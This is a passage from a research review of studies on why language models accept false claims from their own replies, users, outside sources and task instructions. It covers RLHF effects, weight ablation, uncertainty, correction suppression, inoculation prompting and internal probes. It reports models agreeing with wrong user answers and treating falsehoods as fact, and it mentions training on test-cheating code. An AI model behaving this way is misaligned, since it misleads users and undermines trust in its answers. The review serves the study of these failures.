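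The planted errors did not look obviously wrong. For 100 natural errors per model on multiplication, Wu and colleagues drew 10,000 planted errors at the same step. These included an exact copy of the natural error at least 95 per cent of the time. The difference between planted and natural errors probably lies in where they occur. A planted error can land on a step that is easy for the model, so the wrong number stands out. A natural error occurs where the model was already likely to produce the wrong number, so it tends to get the same result when it recomputes the step.

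This makes the finding easier to reconcile with Tsui's. Both studies found that training can teach a model to correct errors that someone else put in its reply. Tsui tested the fine-tuned model only on these inserted errors, while Wu and colleagues also used errors that the model was itself prone to make. Tsui's training traces also came from a reasoning model working through varied problems, while Wu and colleagues produced theirs with fixed rules for two narrow tasks.

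Limited ability probably explains part of the failure on natural errors. Llama solved only 2 per cent of the multiplication problems after training on correct solutions, so it was unlikely to fix its own mistakes. Qwen solved 92 per cent, and this was the only case where recognition of natural errors remained fairly good. But limited ability can't easily explain the Sudoku result, since checking a move against the row, column and box is much easier than finding one.

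Wu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning works better because the model trains on its own mistakes, although they did not train a model that way for comparison. Researchers could also sort the errors a model makes on its own by whether it can do the same step correctly in a fresh session. If training on corrections raised the correction rate only for steps the model can do, fixing the remaining errors would require a more capable model.

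## Is following a wrong prefix the same thing as sycophancy?

A model that builds on a wrong prefix and a model that gives in to a mistaken user both go along with a false statement they would otherwise reject. These may not be the same failure, though, because two findings seem to conflict. The models Tsui tested corrected a user's errors more often than the same errors in their own replies, while research on sycophancy finds that models defer to users too readily.

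The two findings are compatible because the tests make different comparisons. Tsui compared the same error in the user's message and in the model's own reply, whereas a sycophancy test compares a question with and without a user's wrong suggestion. As an invented example, suppose a model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly when nobody suggests an answer, 75 when the user suggests a wrong one, and 30 when the wrong answer is in its own reply. The model defers to the user on 20 questions, but it still corrects the user's errors far more often than its own.

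The same cause could still explain both drops. To find out, we need to know why models defer to users.

### Training on human approval

The usual explanation for sycophancy is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers show people two replies to the same message and ask which is better. They train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the chatbot to write replies that score highly. Sharma and colleagues examined such choices in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) and found that people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

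Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such a preference makes a model more sycophantic. In an idealised version of RLHF, the trained model's probability of giving reply $y$ to message $x$ is

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before this training, $r$ is the reward model's score and $\beta$ is how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose a model agrees with a false claim in 20 per cent of its replies, and agreeing replies all score one point more than correcting ones. With $\beta = 1$, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of $e$, about 2.7, and the model agrees in 40 per cent of its replies. With $\beta = 2$, it agrees in 65 per cent. But if it had agreed in only 1 per cent to begin with, $\beta = 1$ would bring that to less than 3 per cent.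 Training of this kind amplifies a tendency that the model already has, so it does little for claims that the model almost never accepts.

The reward also depends on how strongly people prefer one reply to the other. Suppose people choose the agreeing reply 60 per cent of the time on nine pairs out of ten, and 1 per cent of the time on the tenth, where the error is glaring. Overall, they choose agreement 54 per cent of the time. But reward models are usually fitted to the logarithm of the odds, which here averages 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.1, so the reward would slightly favour correction.

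Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question. The agreeing replies received a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. When the researchers then picked the highest-scoring of several replies, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. Human approval can therefore explain a good deal of sycophancy, although correcting replies scored higher on average on most of these prompts.

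Raters may prefer agreement because they share the user's misconception and think the agreeing reply is right, not because they like flattery. The researchers suggest that this would matter most where users rate the replies to their own messages, but they have not tested it.

None of this readily explains why a model follows a wrong prefix. If the model's own reply contains the claim that 1 + 1 = 3 and the user has expressed no view, the model doesn't please anyone by leaving the mistake in place. Raters might mark down replies that contradict themselves, which would discourage open corrections, but that preference for polish is unrelated to the user's beliefs.

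### Does the false claim have to come from the user?

If models defer to users to win their approval, a false claim should influence them more when it comes from the user than from anyone else. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested this on two current models from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5) and two from OpenAI (the Luna and Terra versions of GPT-5.6). The researchers used only questions that the models answered correctly on their own, taken from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with up to ten options per question.

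They then added one sentence endorsing a wrong option. To make the error tempting, they chose the wrong option that another model, Llama 3.3 70B, rated most likely. Different versions used much the same wording but presented the claim as the user's own belief or as coming from a friend, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources or a lookup tool.

The user had more influence than a friend, but the models adopted the wrong option far more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when the user believed it. Similarly, *Pushback in a Haystack* found that models in five languages objected less to false statements attributed to a textbook than to the same statements attributed to a friend.

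The models also followed an independent source more often when the prompt gave it a higher past accuracy (20, 50 or 90 per cent). A result from a lookup tool was especially persuasive, and most models were swayed nearly as much when the user only reported what the tool had returned. This suggests that they responded more to how good the evidence seemed than to whether the tool or the user supplied it.

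In another version, the user and an outside source each endorsed a different wrong option. When the models changed their answer, they usually sided with the source presented as more trustworthy, often by a large margin.

The researchers also varied whether the prompt told the model that the user would see its reply and could respond, or that only a private grader would see it. The user's false belief moved the models about equally far in both conditions. To check whether the models had simply ignored these instructions, the researchers asked them directly who would see the reply, and added a task in which the choice that earned the most points depended on whether the user would see it. They report that the models understood the difference and used it when it affected their points.

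Shapira, Cheng and Orgad argue from these results that factual sycophancy is a failure of in-context updating, the generally useful process of revising an answer based on new information. On this view, the model gives too much weight to the user's belief as evidence.

The private-grader result is good evidence that these models defer even when the user is not watching. It is weaker evidence about what caused the deference. If approval training had taught a model to favour whatever users assert, that habit could persist when there was no user to please. The model was also told in both conditions that only factual correctness counted, which may have reduced any tendency to please the user.

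Models also seem to respond to who is speaking, as well as to the evidence. For example, the user influences them more than a friend does. The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* found that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were more sycophantic when a prompt began "I believe" than when it began "the user believes". They also agreed more with users who sounded more certain. But these findings may not apply to questions of fact, because the study used subjects such as hobbies and relationships, where there was often no correct answer.

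### Removing the weights that support deference

If deference to users is a form of updating, interfering with one inside a model should affect the other. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tried this on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each model, they collected 512 cases in which it had given in to a user who offered no evidence. They then estimated, for every weight $w$, how much setting it to zero would reduce the probability of those replies. The estimate is

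$$-w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}$$

where $\ell$ is the negative logarithm of the reply's probability. A large positive value means that the reply would become less likely without the weight. After excluding the weights that mattered most to ordinary replies, they set the 1,000 highest-scoring ones to zero, about one in ten million.

None of the examples used to choose the weights mentioned an expert, a textbook or any other outside source. Removing the weights still made the models less responsive to such sources.

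| Measure | Llama, before → after | Qwen, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gives in to the user on new questions | 57.4% → 37.5% | 51.3% → 29.4% |
| Gives in when the user offers an argument | 89.7% → 55.4% | 72.1% → 45.5% |
| Shift towards the user's wrong answer (log-odds) | 5.59 → 3.63 | 16.37 → 9.42 |
| Shift towards a reliable source's correct answer (log-odds) | 6.14 → 2.86 | 24.86 → 18.72 |
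| Accuracy on MMLU | 57.0% → 57.7% | 67.9% → 64.3% |

Zeroing 1,000 random weights of similar size and location barely changed how often the models gave in, so the effect depends on which weights are zeroed. The models could still learn the meaning of made-up labels from examples in the prompt, so they were still using at least some of their context.

Llama lost more of its useful updating than Qwen did. Llama's shift towards a reliable source's correct answer fell by 53 per cent, and its shift towards the user's wrong answer fell by 35 per cent. In Qwen, the useful shift fell by 25 per cent and the harmful one by 42 per cent. So the two behaviours overlap, but it may be possible to reduce one more than the other.

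A second selection of weights supports the idea that the two behaviours partly overlap. The researchers selected 1,000 weights using only claims from reliable sources, with no user opinion in the prompts, and about a third matched the original selection. When they repeated the original selection with different examples, the overlap was 70 to 85 per cent. A third is far above chance for models with billions of weights, but many components may still serve only one of the behaviours. Removing the weights also had no consistent effect on flattering feedback or on validating a user's personal choices, which suggests that "sycophancy" covers several things.

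The same method could test whether following a forced prefix belongs with them. If models follow a wrong prefix for the same reason they follow a wrong user, they should correct errors in their own replies more often once these weights are removed.

### Giving in when unsure

A model that was guessing has little reason to defend its guess, so some deference may reflect uncertainty. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tested this by asking seven models the same multiple-choice question many times, 100 times each for open models and 50 for GPT-5.4. They measured how much the answers varied using entropy:

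$$H = -\sum_a \hat p(a)\log_2 \hat p(a)$$

Here $\hat p(a)$ is the share of attempts in which the model chose option $a$. If the answer is always the same, $H$ is 0. If the answers are split evenly between two options, $H$ is 1, and among four options it is 2.

The model then chose among four options, and the user suggested a new, wrong one. The table shows how often the seven models switched to it, on average. "Certain" means $H$ was 0.

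| Questions | Certain | Uncertain | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% | 31.3% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% | 26.6% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% | 12.6% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% | 19.2% |

The models switched more often when they were uncertain, sometimes by a wide margin. On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B switched in 7.0 per cent of cases when certain and 77.2 per cent when uncertain. The questions that models are uncertain about are probably also harder, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of uncertainty, but we would expect this pattern if models update on the user's suggestion.

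But excluding the uncertain questions lowered the average switching rate by only two to three percentage points. Most of the measured deference remained, because the models were certain about most questions and still switched their answers on many of them.

Guo and colleagues call switching under certainty "pure sycophancy" and attribute it to alignment training. The experiment doesn't establish that cause, since a model that gave too much weight to any claim in its context would behave the same way. An $H$ of 0 also shows only that the model is consistent. The researchers did not require the first answer to be right, so in some of the "certain" cases the model may have switched from one wrong answer to another.

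Uncertainty is an even weaker explanation when the error is in the model's own reply. It might explain some of the uncorrected mistakes in Tsui's harder math problems, but it can hardly explain why a model fails to correct 1 + 1 = 3.

### When a false claim is part of a task

Users also build errors into their requests without arguing for them. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to describe the features of Tesla's Model S when it launched in 2008. DeepSeek-V3.2 replied that customers first received the car in 2012. When the same request came from someone writing a literature review who wanted formal prose in a particular format, the model accepted the false date.

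The researchers call this correction suppression. They tested eight models on 300 false premises, such as wrong dates, invented events and nonexistent software versions. Each premise appeared once on its own and in up to ten versions of a routine task. These versions combined details about the user, output requirements and an instruction discouraging unrequested comment. Among the premises a model corrected when they appeared alone, the suppression rate is the share it treated as established fact in at least one version of the task.

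| Model | Corrected when alone | Suppression rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 89.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 81.2% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 96.3% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 19.3% |

These rates are much higher than the chance that a single request will go wrong, because one failure in ten attempts is enough to count. If a model had an independent 4 per cent chance of accepting a false premise in each task version, it would do so at least once in ten versions about a third of the time. A separate experiment measured the rates for single requests and the effect of each part of the task text. The table gives the share of replies that treated the falsehood as fact.

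| Request | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Grok 4.1 Fast | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premise only | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 3.3% | 0.7% |
| With details about the user | 0.3% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 8.0% | 0.3% |
| With a length limit | 17.7% | 9.0% | 0.0% | 12.7% | 24.7% | 0.7% |
| With a mild instruction not to comment | 14.3% | 12.0% | 1.4% | 14.4% | 28.7% | 0.7% |
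| With all parts of the task | 58.3% | 30.0% | 4.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 4.3% |

Details about the user had almost no effect on most models, which counts against the idea that they were deferring to the user's status. The length limit and the instruction not to comment had a much larger effect.

### How far is the silence obedience?

A model that does not comment on a false date after the user has asked for no extra remarks is partly following instructions. With a 50-word limit and no instruction about comments, GPT-5.1 treated the falsehood as fact in 10.3 per cent of replies. The rate rose to 18.3 per cent with a mild instruction not to comment, 87.3 per cent with an explicit one, and 90.0 per cent with an order to state the material as fact without caveats. Much of the model's silence under the two strongest instructions is therefore obedience.

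But a model can follow an instruction not to comment without repeating a falsehood. Asked about the Model S, it could write 2012 instead of 2008 and add nothing. Chen and colleagues count a silent fix like this as a correction, so the model would still pass. A silent fix isn't always possible, though. One false premise is that OpenAI and Anthropic merged in 2024, and a model asked to analyze the merger must either object or make something up. An instruction to state everything as fact leaves even less room for correction, because it is effectively an instruction to state the falsehood.

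Lack of space doesn't explain the result either. Gemini 3 Flash treated the falsehood as fact in 39.5 per cent of replies with a limit of 3,000 words, which leaves ample room for a correction, compared with 14.7 per cent without a limit. The limit may make the request look more like an assignment to complete.

*Pushback in a Haystack* shows that a task can make models correct false statements less often, even without an instruction to keep quiet. Users either asked directly whether a false statement was true or asked for search terms, study resources or academic papers about it. Most of the seven models objected to the statement less often when asked for material, although the two Qwen models showed little difference. Across all these requests for material, the models objected in 65.3 per cent of replies.

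The objections were often hard to recognise. In 29.4 per cent of all replies to these requests, the model combined an objection with praise or confirmation, usually putting the positive part first. A study with 300 people found that readers could take a reply containing an objection as neutral or as support for the false claim. A score that counts any objection as a correction will therefore include replies that readers may not recognise as corrections.

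### What happens inside the model, and two attempts to change it

Chen and colleagues argue that the model detects the false premise but the task stops it from acting on this. They examined 134 premises that Qwen3.5-9B corrected when they were presented alone but accepted within a task. At the tokens of the false premise, the model's activations were nearly identical in the two conditions, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 (1 means that two vectors point the same way). The premise's perplexity, a measure of how unexpected text is to the model, was also similar in the two conditions, with a correlation of 0.96.

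This is weaker evidence of error detection than it may seem. The premise was worded the same in both conditions, so we would expect similar activations and similar surprise whether or not the model had detected an error. Obscure true statements can also produce high surprise. The experiment did not compare each premise with a true version. If surprise were higher for "launched in 2008" than for "launched in 2012", and the task did not change that difference, the claim would be much stronger.

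The researchers also looked at the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the reply begins. In the middle layers, these activations clearly separated the prompts that led to corrections from those that led to compliance. But the prompts that led to corrections were all bare premises, while the others all contained task instructions, so the separation may partly reflect that difference in the text. A cleaner test would compare tasks in which the model corrected the premise with similar tasks in which it did not.

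Attention, which determines how much a model draws on each earlier token, also differed between the conditions. In early layers, the premise received about 0.6 times as much attention within a task as it did alone, perhaps partly because a longer prompt contains more text to attend to. In later layers, it received 2 to 2.3 times as much within the task, which length cannot explain. The researchers interpret this as the model returning to the false claim after it has settled on compliance.

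They used these measurements to design two interventions that need no further training. Correction Direction Steering subtracts the average activations for the task prompts from those for the bare premises, then adds the resulting direction at a middle layer as the model writes. Dynamic Payload Amplification finds the stretch of the prompt that gains the most attention between early and late layers, usually the false claim, and strengthens its influence on each new token. The table shows the results on the 134 premises and accuracy on 233 MMLU-Pro questions.

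| Method | Qwen: corrected | Qwen: MMLU-Pro | Llama: corrected | Llama: MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.0% | 77.6% | 39.6% | 21.4% |
| Instruction to check facts | 20.5% | 78.9% | 38.1% | 20.6% |
| Correction Direction Steering | 58.2% | 61.0% | 53.7% | 34.0% |
| Dynamic Payload Amplification | 32.8% | 86.7% | 50.0% | 28.8% |

Qwen starts at zero because the researchers selected the premises from its failures. Steering restored more than half of its corrections, but its accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell by nearly 17 points. Amplification restored fewer and seemed to improve accuracy, but each of Qwen's accuracy figures has a margin of error of roughly five points because there were only 233 questions. DoLa, an older method, corrected 34.3 per cent on Qwen, slightly more than amplification, but took more than twice as long to run.

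In a separate check on Qwen, the learned direction raised the correction rate from zero to 50 per cent, while a random direction raised it to only 10 per cent. The learned direction therefore has a specific effect, but it might still make the model object to any premise, true or false. The test can't rule this out because it used only false premises.

### Which explanation covers which case?

The next table uses the Australian example to compare four ways an error can reach the model. The entries are judgements based on the studies above, because no single experiment has tested all four.

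| Source of the error | Example | Explanations that fit | Explanations that fit poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own words | The reply begins "The capital of Australia is Sydney" | Habits of continuing text; the way the model handles its own messages | Approval; uncertainty on easy questions |
| The user's belief | "I believe the answer is Sydney" | Approval during training; too much weight on claims in the prompt; uncertainty | Obedience to an instruction |
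| A third party's claim | "A textbook gives the answer as Sydney" | Updating on apparent evidence; uncertainty | Approval |
| A task instruction | "Explain why Sydney became the capital. No extra comments." | Obedience; focus on completing the task | Ignorance, as models usually correct the claim when it is alone |

In-context updating explains the second and third cases well. It could also apply to the model's own words if chat training has taught the model to treat them as unusually reliable. But that is speculation, and the model may end its reply just because the statement looks finished.

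Tsui's fine-tuning experiment suggests that the first two cases can change independently, because the model became much better at correcting itself but worse at correcting the user on two of the three question sets. If a single tendency to defer caused both failures, we would expect them to improve together.

Following a wrong prefix is therefore probably not the same thing as sycophancy, although both may come partly from a general tendency to build on whatever is in the context. A direct test would put the same wrong answers in all four places, give models the same room to reply, and check whether models that resist them in one place also resist them in the others.

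### Why reducing sycophancy can reduce useful updating

If a model defers to users because it updates too readily, making it less deferential may also make it ignore good evidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad measured how often models adopted an answer when it came from the user and when it came from a credible source. Half the suggestions were wrong answers to questions the model had first answered correctly, and half were right answers to questions it had first got wrong.

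| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted a credible source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Because of this mixture, 21 and 78 per cent are not sycophancy rates, but they do limit how often each model could have accepted right or wrong suggestions. Opus 5 could have accepted at most 54 per cent of a credible source's right suggestions, even if it rejected all the wrong ones. Sonnet 5 must have accepted at least 96 per cent of a credible source's wrong suggestions and at least 56 per cent of the user's. Opus 5 looks better on a test of sycophancy, but it also seems to reject many corrections it should accept.

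How far a model should move depends on how sure it already is. Suppose a question has ten options and a source is right 90 per cent of the time, with its mistakes spread evenly over the wrong options. By Bayes' rule, the source's endorsement multiplies the odds on an option by 0.9/(0.1/9), or 81. A model that gives its own answer a probability of 95 per cent and the endorsed one 5 per cent should switch. At 99 and 1 per cent, it should narrowly keep its answer. A user who is right half the time multiplies the odds by only 9, too little to change either answer. So following a textbook can be reasonable even when the textbook turns out to be wrong.

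Simple remedies for sycophancy tended to make models less likely to adopt answers from credible sources as well as from users. The researchers tried system prompts that warned only against deferring to the user, and steering in the open models. The two adoption rates fell together, with correlations of 0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for the open ones. Some prompts also hurt performance more broadly. One that told the model to reflect cut Llama's rate of giving in from 57.4 to 21.8 per cent, but it also cut accuracy on MMLU from 57.0 to 35.9 per cent.

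The trade-off also appears outside factual questions. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy in longer conversations, checks whether a model still offers validation when it is appropriate. A prompt that demanded strict attention to facts produced the least sycophancy, but the four models then failed to give appropriate validation in 8.2 to 41.8 per cent of cases. A more balanced prompt cut GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy rate from 27.4 to 8.2 per cent without causing this problem. The researchers tuned that prompt by hand to do well on their own test, so it may not work as well elsewhere.

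Inoculation prompting is meant to prevent the problem during training. Developers request the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts, hoping that the model will not show it when the request is absent. Anthropic's example is training on code that cheats its tests, with a prompt that includes an instruction to hard-code the solution.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) applied this to sycophancy in Gemma 2B, a very small model. In the training conversations, a user proposed a correct solution to a greatest common divisor problem. Without inoculation, the model learned to confirm wrong solutions too. Most inoculation prompts that asserted the user was correct reduced this effect.

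A model can stop agreeing with a user's wrong answer without correcting it. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* rebuilt the task and tested 16 prompts in two positions with four random seeds. Prompts placed after the user's message reduced agreement with wrong answers the most, by an average of 20.9 percentage points. But in every condition, fewer than 0.6 per cent of replies rejected the user's answer and gave the right one. Instead, the models refused the task, gave no usable answer, avoided taking a clear position or appeared to disagree while keeping the user's wrong answer.

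A likely reason is that the original training conversations contained no corrections. If the user is always right, the training data has no examples of finding a mistake and working out the right divisor. An added instruction can make the model less likely to learn agreement, but doesn't teach it what to do instead. Tsui's fine-tuning data did contain corrections, and the correction rate for errors in the model's own replies rose.

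*Inoculate or reflect* shows why a test also needs users who are right. It compared a strong form of inoculation with a repair method that trained the model on written reflections but not on rewritten answers. When users were mistaken, the repair method did better, with sycophancy at 1.78 per cent against 5.19 per cent for inoculation. But when users gave a correct answer, the repaired model disputed it 54.3 per cent of the time, compared with 14.7 per cent after inoculation and 13.2 per cent for the untrained model.

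## Does the model still register the right answer while it gives the wrong one?

Some models seem to register that a claim is false while they agree with it. Researchers have found that a model's activations can differ between true and false claims even when its reply to both is the same. But this difference doesn't necessarily encode the right answer, and the model may not use it.

### Three meanings of "the model knows"

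In a forced-prefix test, a model normally counts as knowing that Canberra is the capital of Australia if it gives that answer when the question stands alone. Under a looser standard, it counts as knowing if it answers "Canberra" to at least one rewording of the question. The loosest standard ignores the reply and requires only that a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, can pick out the right answer.

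These standards can give different results for the same model. Suppose a model answers Sydney to "What is the capital of Australia?" but Canberra to "Which city is the Australian capital?", and a probe picks Canberra both times. The model doesn't know the answer if we judge by the original question alone, but it does by the other two standards. If every wording produced Sydney and the probe still picked Canberra, the probe result would be the only sign that the model knows the answer.

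In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) applied the rewording standard to trivia questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly. They asked each question again in different words, with different instructions and sampling settings, without adding hints. If any version produced the right answer, they counted the knowledge as accessible. With ten rewordings, they found accessible knowledge behind 62 per cent of the wrong answers. In another 36 per cent, the models were confidently wrong every time.

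One right answer is an easy standard to meet, because a model that guesses repeatedly has a fair chance of being right at least once. Among questions with accessible answers, the median success rate over 30 rewordings was only 17 per cent for Gemma and 13 per cent for Llama. Kim and colleagues checked that the rewordings did not make the right answer more predictable. This rules out hints in the rewordings, but some of the right answers could still be lucky guesses.

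When an added instruction let the models say they didn't know, the share of errors in which they were confidently wrong every time fell from 36 to 4 per cent, and most of the others became admissions of uncertainty. Methods that read a model's activations also detected these persistent errors better than methods that relied on what the model wrote. So a model can contain some sign that its answer is doubtful even when no tested wording gets it to give the right one.

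The probe standard comes from *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* by Park, Pyun and Jo (2026). They trained a probe to predict the correct option from the activations just before the model answers, then compared the probe's accuracy with the model's.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B's answers | Probe on Llama | Qwen2.5 7B's answers | Probe on Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
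| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 56.7% | 76.3% | 58.8% | 80.1% |
| BBQ-Age (social bias) | 59.9% | 89.2% | 83.2% | 92.5% |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 32.6% | 36.7% | 47.8% | 50.3% |
| MMLU STEM | 54.7% | 54.9% | 65.2% | 65.4% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 85.0% | 85.2% | 90.9% | 90.9% |

The gap is large for misconceptions and bias, and close to zero on most knowledge questions. Where it is large, part of it may come from the probe learning patterns in the benchmark. About half of the questions in BBQ have "undetermined" as the right answer. Llama chose that option in 13 to 27 per cent of cases and the probe in 38 to 51 per cent. Researchers train the probe on the correct answers, so it could become much more accurate just by learning that "undetermined" is often right.

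On ordinary factual questions, the probe found little beyond what was already in the models' answers. But these tests did not suggest wrong answers to the models. A model that answers Canberra on its own might keep or lose its internal preference for Canberra after someone suggests Sydney.

### Do later layers replace the right answer?

One explanation is that the model's middle layers favour the right answer and later layers override it. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, found an early version of this pattern. They gave 11 models up to 40 labelled examples followed by a new item to classify. In one condition, all the labels were consistently wrong. For example, every positive film review was labelled negative and every negative one positive.

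To see how the answer developed, the researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer. In the early layers, accuracy was similar whether the examples were true or false. It then diverged sharply at a "critical layer", rising with true examples and falling with false ones. For GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the divergence happened at about the same layer on nearly every dataset.

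| GPT-J's average accuracy on 14 datasets | True examples | False examples |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 65.5% | 37.4% |
| Layers after 16 removed | 64.0% | 47.7% |

Removing the later layers recovered about 10 of the 28 points that GPT-J lost to the false examples. This supports the idea that later layers override the right answer, but the shortened model was still 16 points worse with false examples than with true ones, so much of the loss had already occurred by layer 16. In the larger GPT-NeoX, removing the later layers improved accuracy with false examples by less than one point, which is within the margin of error.

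Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect to attention heads in the later layers that attend to similar earlier examples and copy their labels. If the prompt labels tomato, garlic and kale as "sport", such a head makes "sport" more likely as the label for beet. They selected five of these heads in GPT-J using one artificial dataset. Disabling them reduced the gap between true and false examples by an average of 38.9 per cent on 14 other datasets, while disabling five random heads barely reduced it.

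Following a consistent set of odd labels can be a sensible way to do the task, so it is not quite the same as accepting a false claim. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a case closer to factual sycophancy in *When Truth Is Overridden*. They gave seven models of about 7 billion parameters multiple-choice questions from MMLU and added a statement that the user believed a randomly chosen wrong option. On average, the models chose the user's option 63.7 per cent of the time. That rate includes questions they would have got wrong anyway, and random guessing would match the user's option 25 per cent of the time.

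For two of the models, they scored how strongly each layer favoured a given option $x$:

$$DS(x) = \frac{l_x - l_{\text{low}}}{l_{\text{high}} - l_{\text{low}}}$$

Here $l_x$ is the score that the logit lens gives option $x$, and $l_{\text{low}}$ and $l_{\text{high}}$ are the lowest and highest scores among the four options. An option gets 1 if it has the highest score at a given layer and 0 if it has the lowest. In Llama-3.1-8B, neither the right option nor the user's was clearly ahead in the first ten layers. Between layers 16 and 19, the right answer pulled ahead unless the prompt included the user's opinion, in which case the user's answer did.

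Wang and colleagues note that, with an opinion in the prompt, the model never developed a strong preference for the correct option. So despite the paper's title, later layers did not replace a right answer. The user's belief seems to have stopped a preference for it from forming.

They also swapped activations between runs with and without the user's opinion. Putting activations from the run without the opinion into the run with it reduced Llama's agreement by 36 per cent, and the reverse swap induced agreement. But they made the swap at layer 32, the model's last layer, where activations nearly determine the answer. Replacing them there comes close to replacing the answer itself, so the swap can't show where the opinion took effect.

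Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, looked for a late override in three models, using prompts in which a user states a wrong answer and asks whether it is correct. Pandey measured the difference at each layer between prompts where the model ended up agreeing and prompts where it ended up disagreeing. In Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, this difference peaked in the middle-to-late layers, where it was 127 per cent and 89 per cent larger, respectively, than at the end. In Llama-3.1-70B, it was largest at the final layer.

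Pandey takes a peak before the end as a sign that the model settles on the right answer and then overrides it. The measure doesn't really show this. Suppose the middle layers favoured disagreement in both groups, with scores of 6 and 5, and later layers reversed one group, so that the scores became 3 and −3. The difference between the groups would grow from 1 to 6. If the difference shrinks, the two groups were already well apart in the middle layers. To find an override, we would need to see the middle layers favour disagreement on the prompts where the model finally agreed.

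There is therefore limited evidence that the right answer comes first and the wrong one then replaces it. In a weaker version of the account, which doesn't require this sequence, some of the model's components may register that the claim is false while others determine the reply.

### The same attention heads respond to false statements and mistaken users

Most of Pandey's evidence concerns this weaker version. If a model checks a user's claim the same way it checks any other statement, the same attention heads should respond to errors in both cases. The study tested this in twelve open models from Google, Alibaba, Meta, Mistral AI and Microsoft, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

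In the user setting, each prompt contains a belief about a trivia question, followed by "Am I correct?" The belief is wrong in half the prompts and right in the other half. In the neutral setting, each prompt contains an answer to a trivia question, followed by a question about whether that answer is true or false. Each comparison used 200 pairs, and no trivia question appeared in both settings.

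Within each setting, the study ranked the heads by how much their output changed between right and wrong answers. For a head $h$, the score is

$$w_h = \left\lVert W_O^{h}\left(\bar v_h^{\text{wrong}} - \bar v_h^{\text{right}}\right)\right\rVert$$

where $\bar v_h$ is the average information that the head has gathered at the last token of the prompt, and the matrix $W_O^{h}$ turns this into the head's contribution to the model's activations. The double bars give the length of the resulting vector. A high score means that the head's output differs a lot between right and wrong answers, whichever way it differs.

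The study then counted how many heads were near the top of both rankings. For a model with $N$ heads, it took the top $\sqrt{N}$ from each ranking, rounded up, because two random lists of that length would share about one head. Some of the results follow.

| Model | Heads in the model | Length of each top list | Heads on both lists | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 19 | 11 | 58% |
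| Gemma-2-2B | 208 | 15 | 13 | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 32 | 21 | 66% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,152 | 34 | 25 | 74% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 1,600 | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5,120 | 72 | 57 | 79% |

Across the twelve models, the overlap ranged from 40 to 87 per cent, with a median of 67 per cent, far more than expected by chance. Some of the overlap comes from heads that respond to many kinds of text, since 5 of Gemma-2-2B's top 15 heads were also top heads for a task that did not involve correctness. For a different task that did involve correctness, the overlap was still 13 of 15.

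The shared heads do not always make the same contribution in both settings. For the top 20 heads in each of six models, Pandey compared the direction of the change using cosine similarity, which is 0 for unrelated directions. The averages ranged from 0.43 to 0.81, and in five of the six models, at least one head's changes in the two settings had somewhat opposite directions.

The heads' contributions differ even more clearly for opinions. When users stated opinions on contested questions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, many of the same heads again ranked near the top, but their output was almost unrelated to the direction for factual errors. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) also compared factual and opinion sycophancy, and found a more unified representation in Gemma-3-12B and more distinct ones in Llama-3.1-8B.

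### Tracing the connections

A head can respond to an error without affecting the reply, so Pandey also tested for an effect with activation patching. While the model reads a prompt with a wrong answer, the researcher replaces one head's output with the output it produced on the matching prompt with a right answer. The change in the model's preference between agreeing and disagreeing measures that head's influence.

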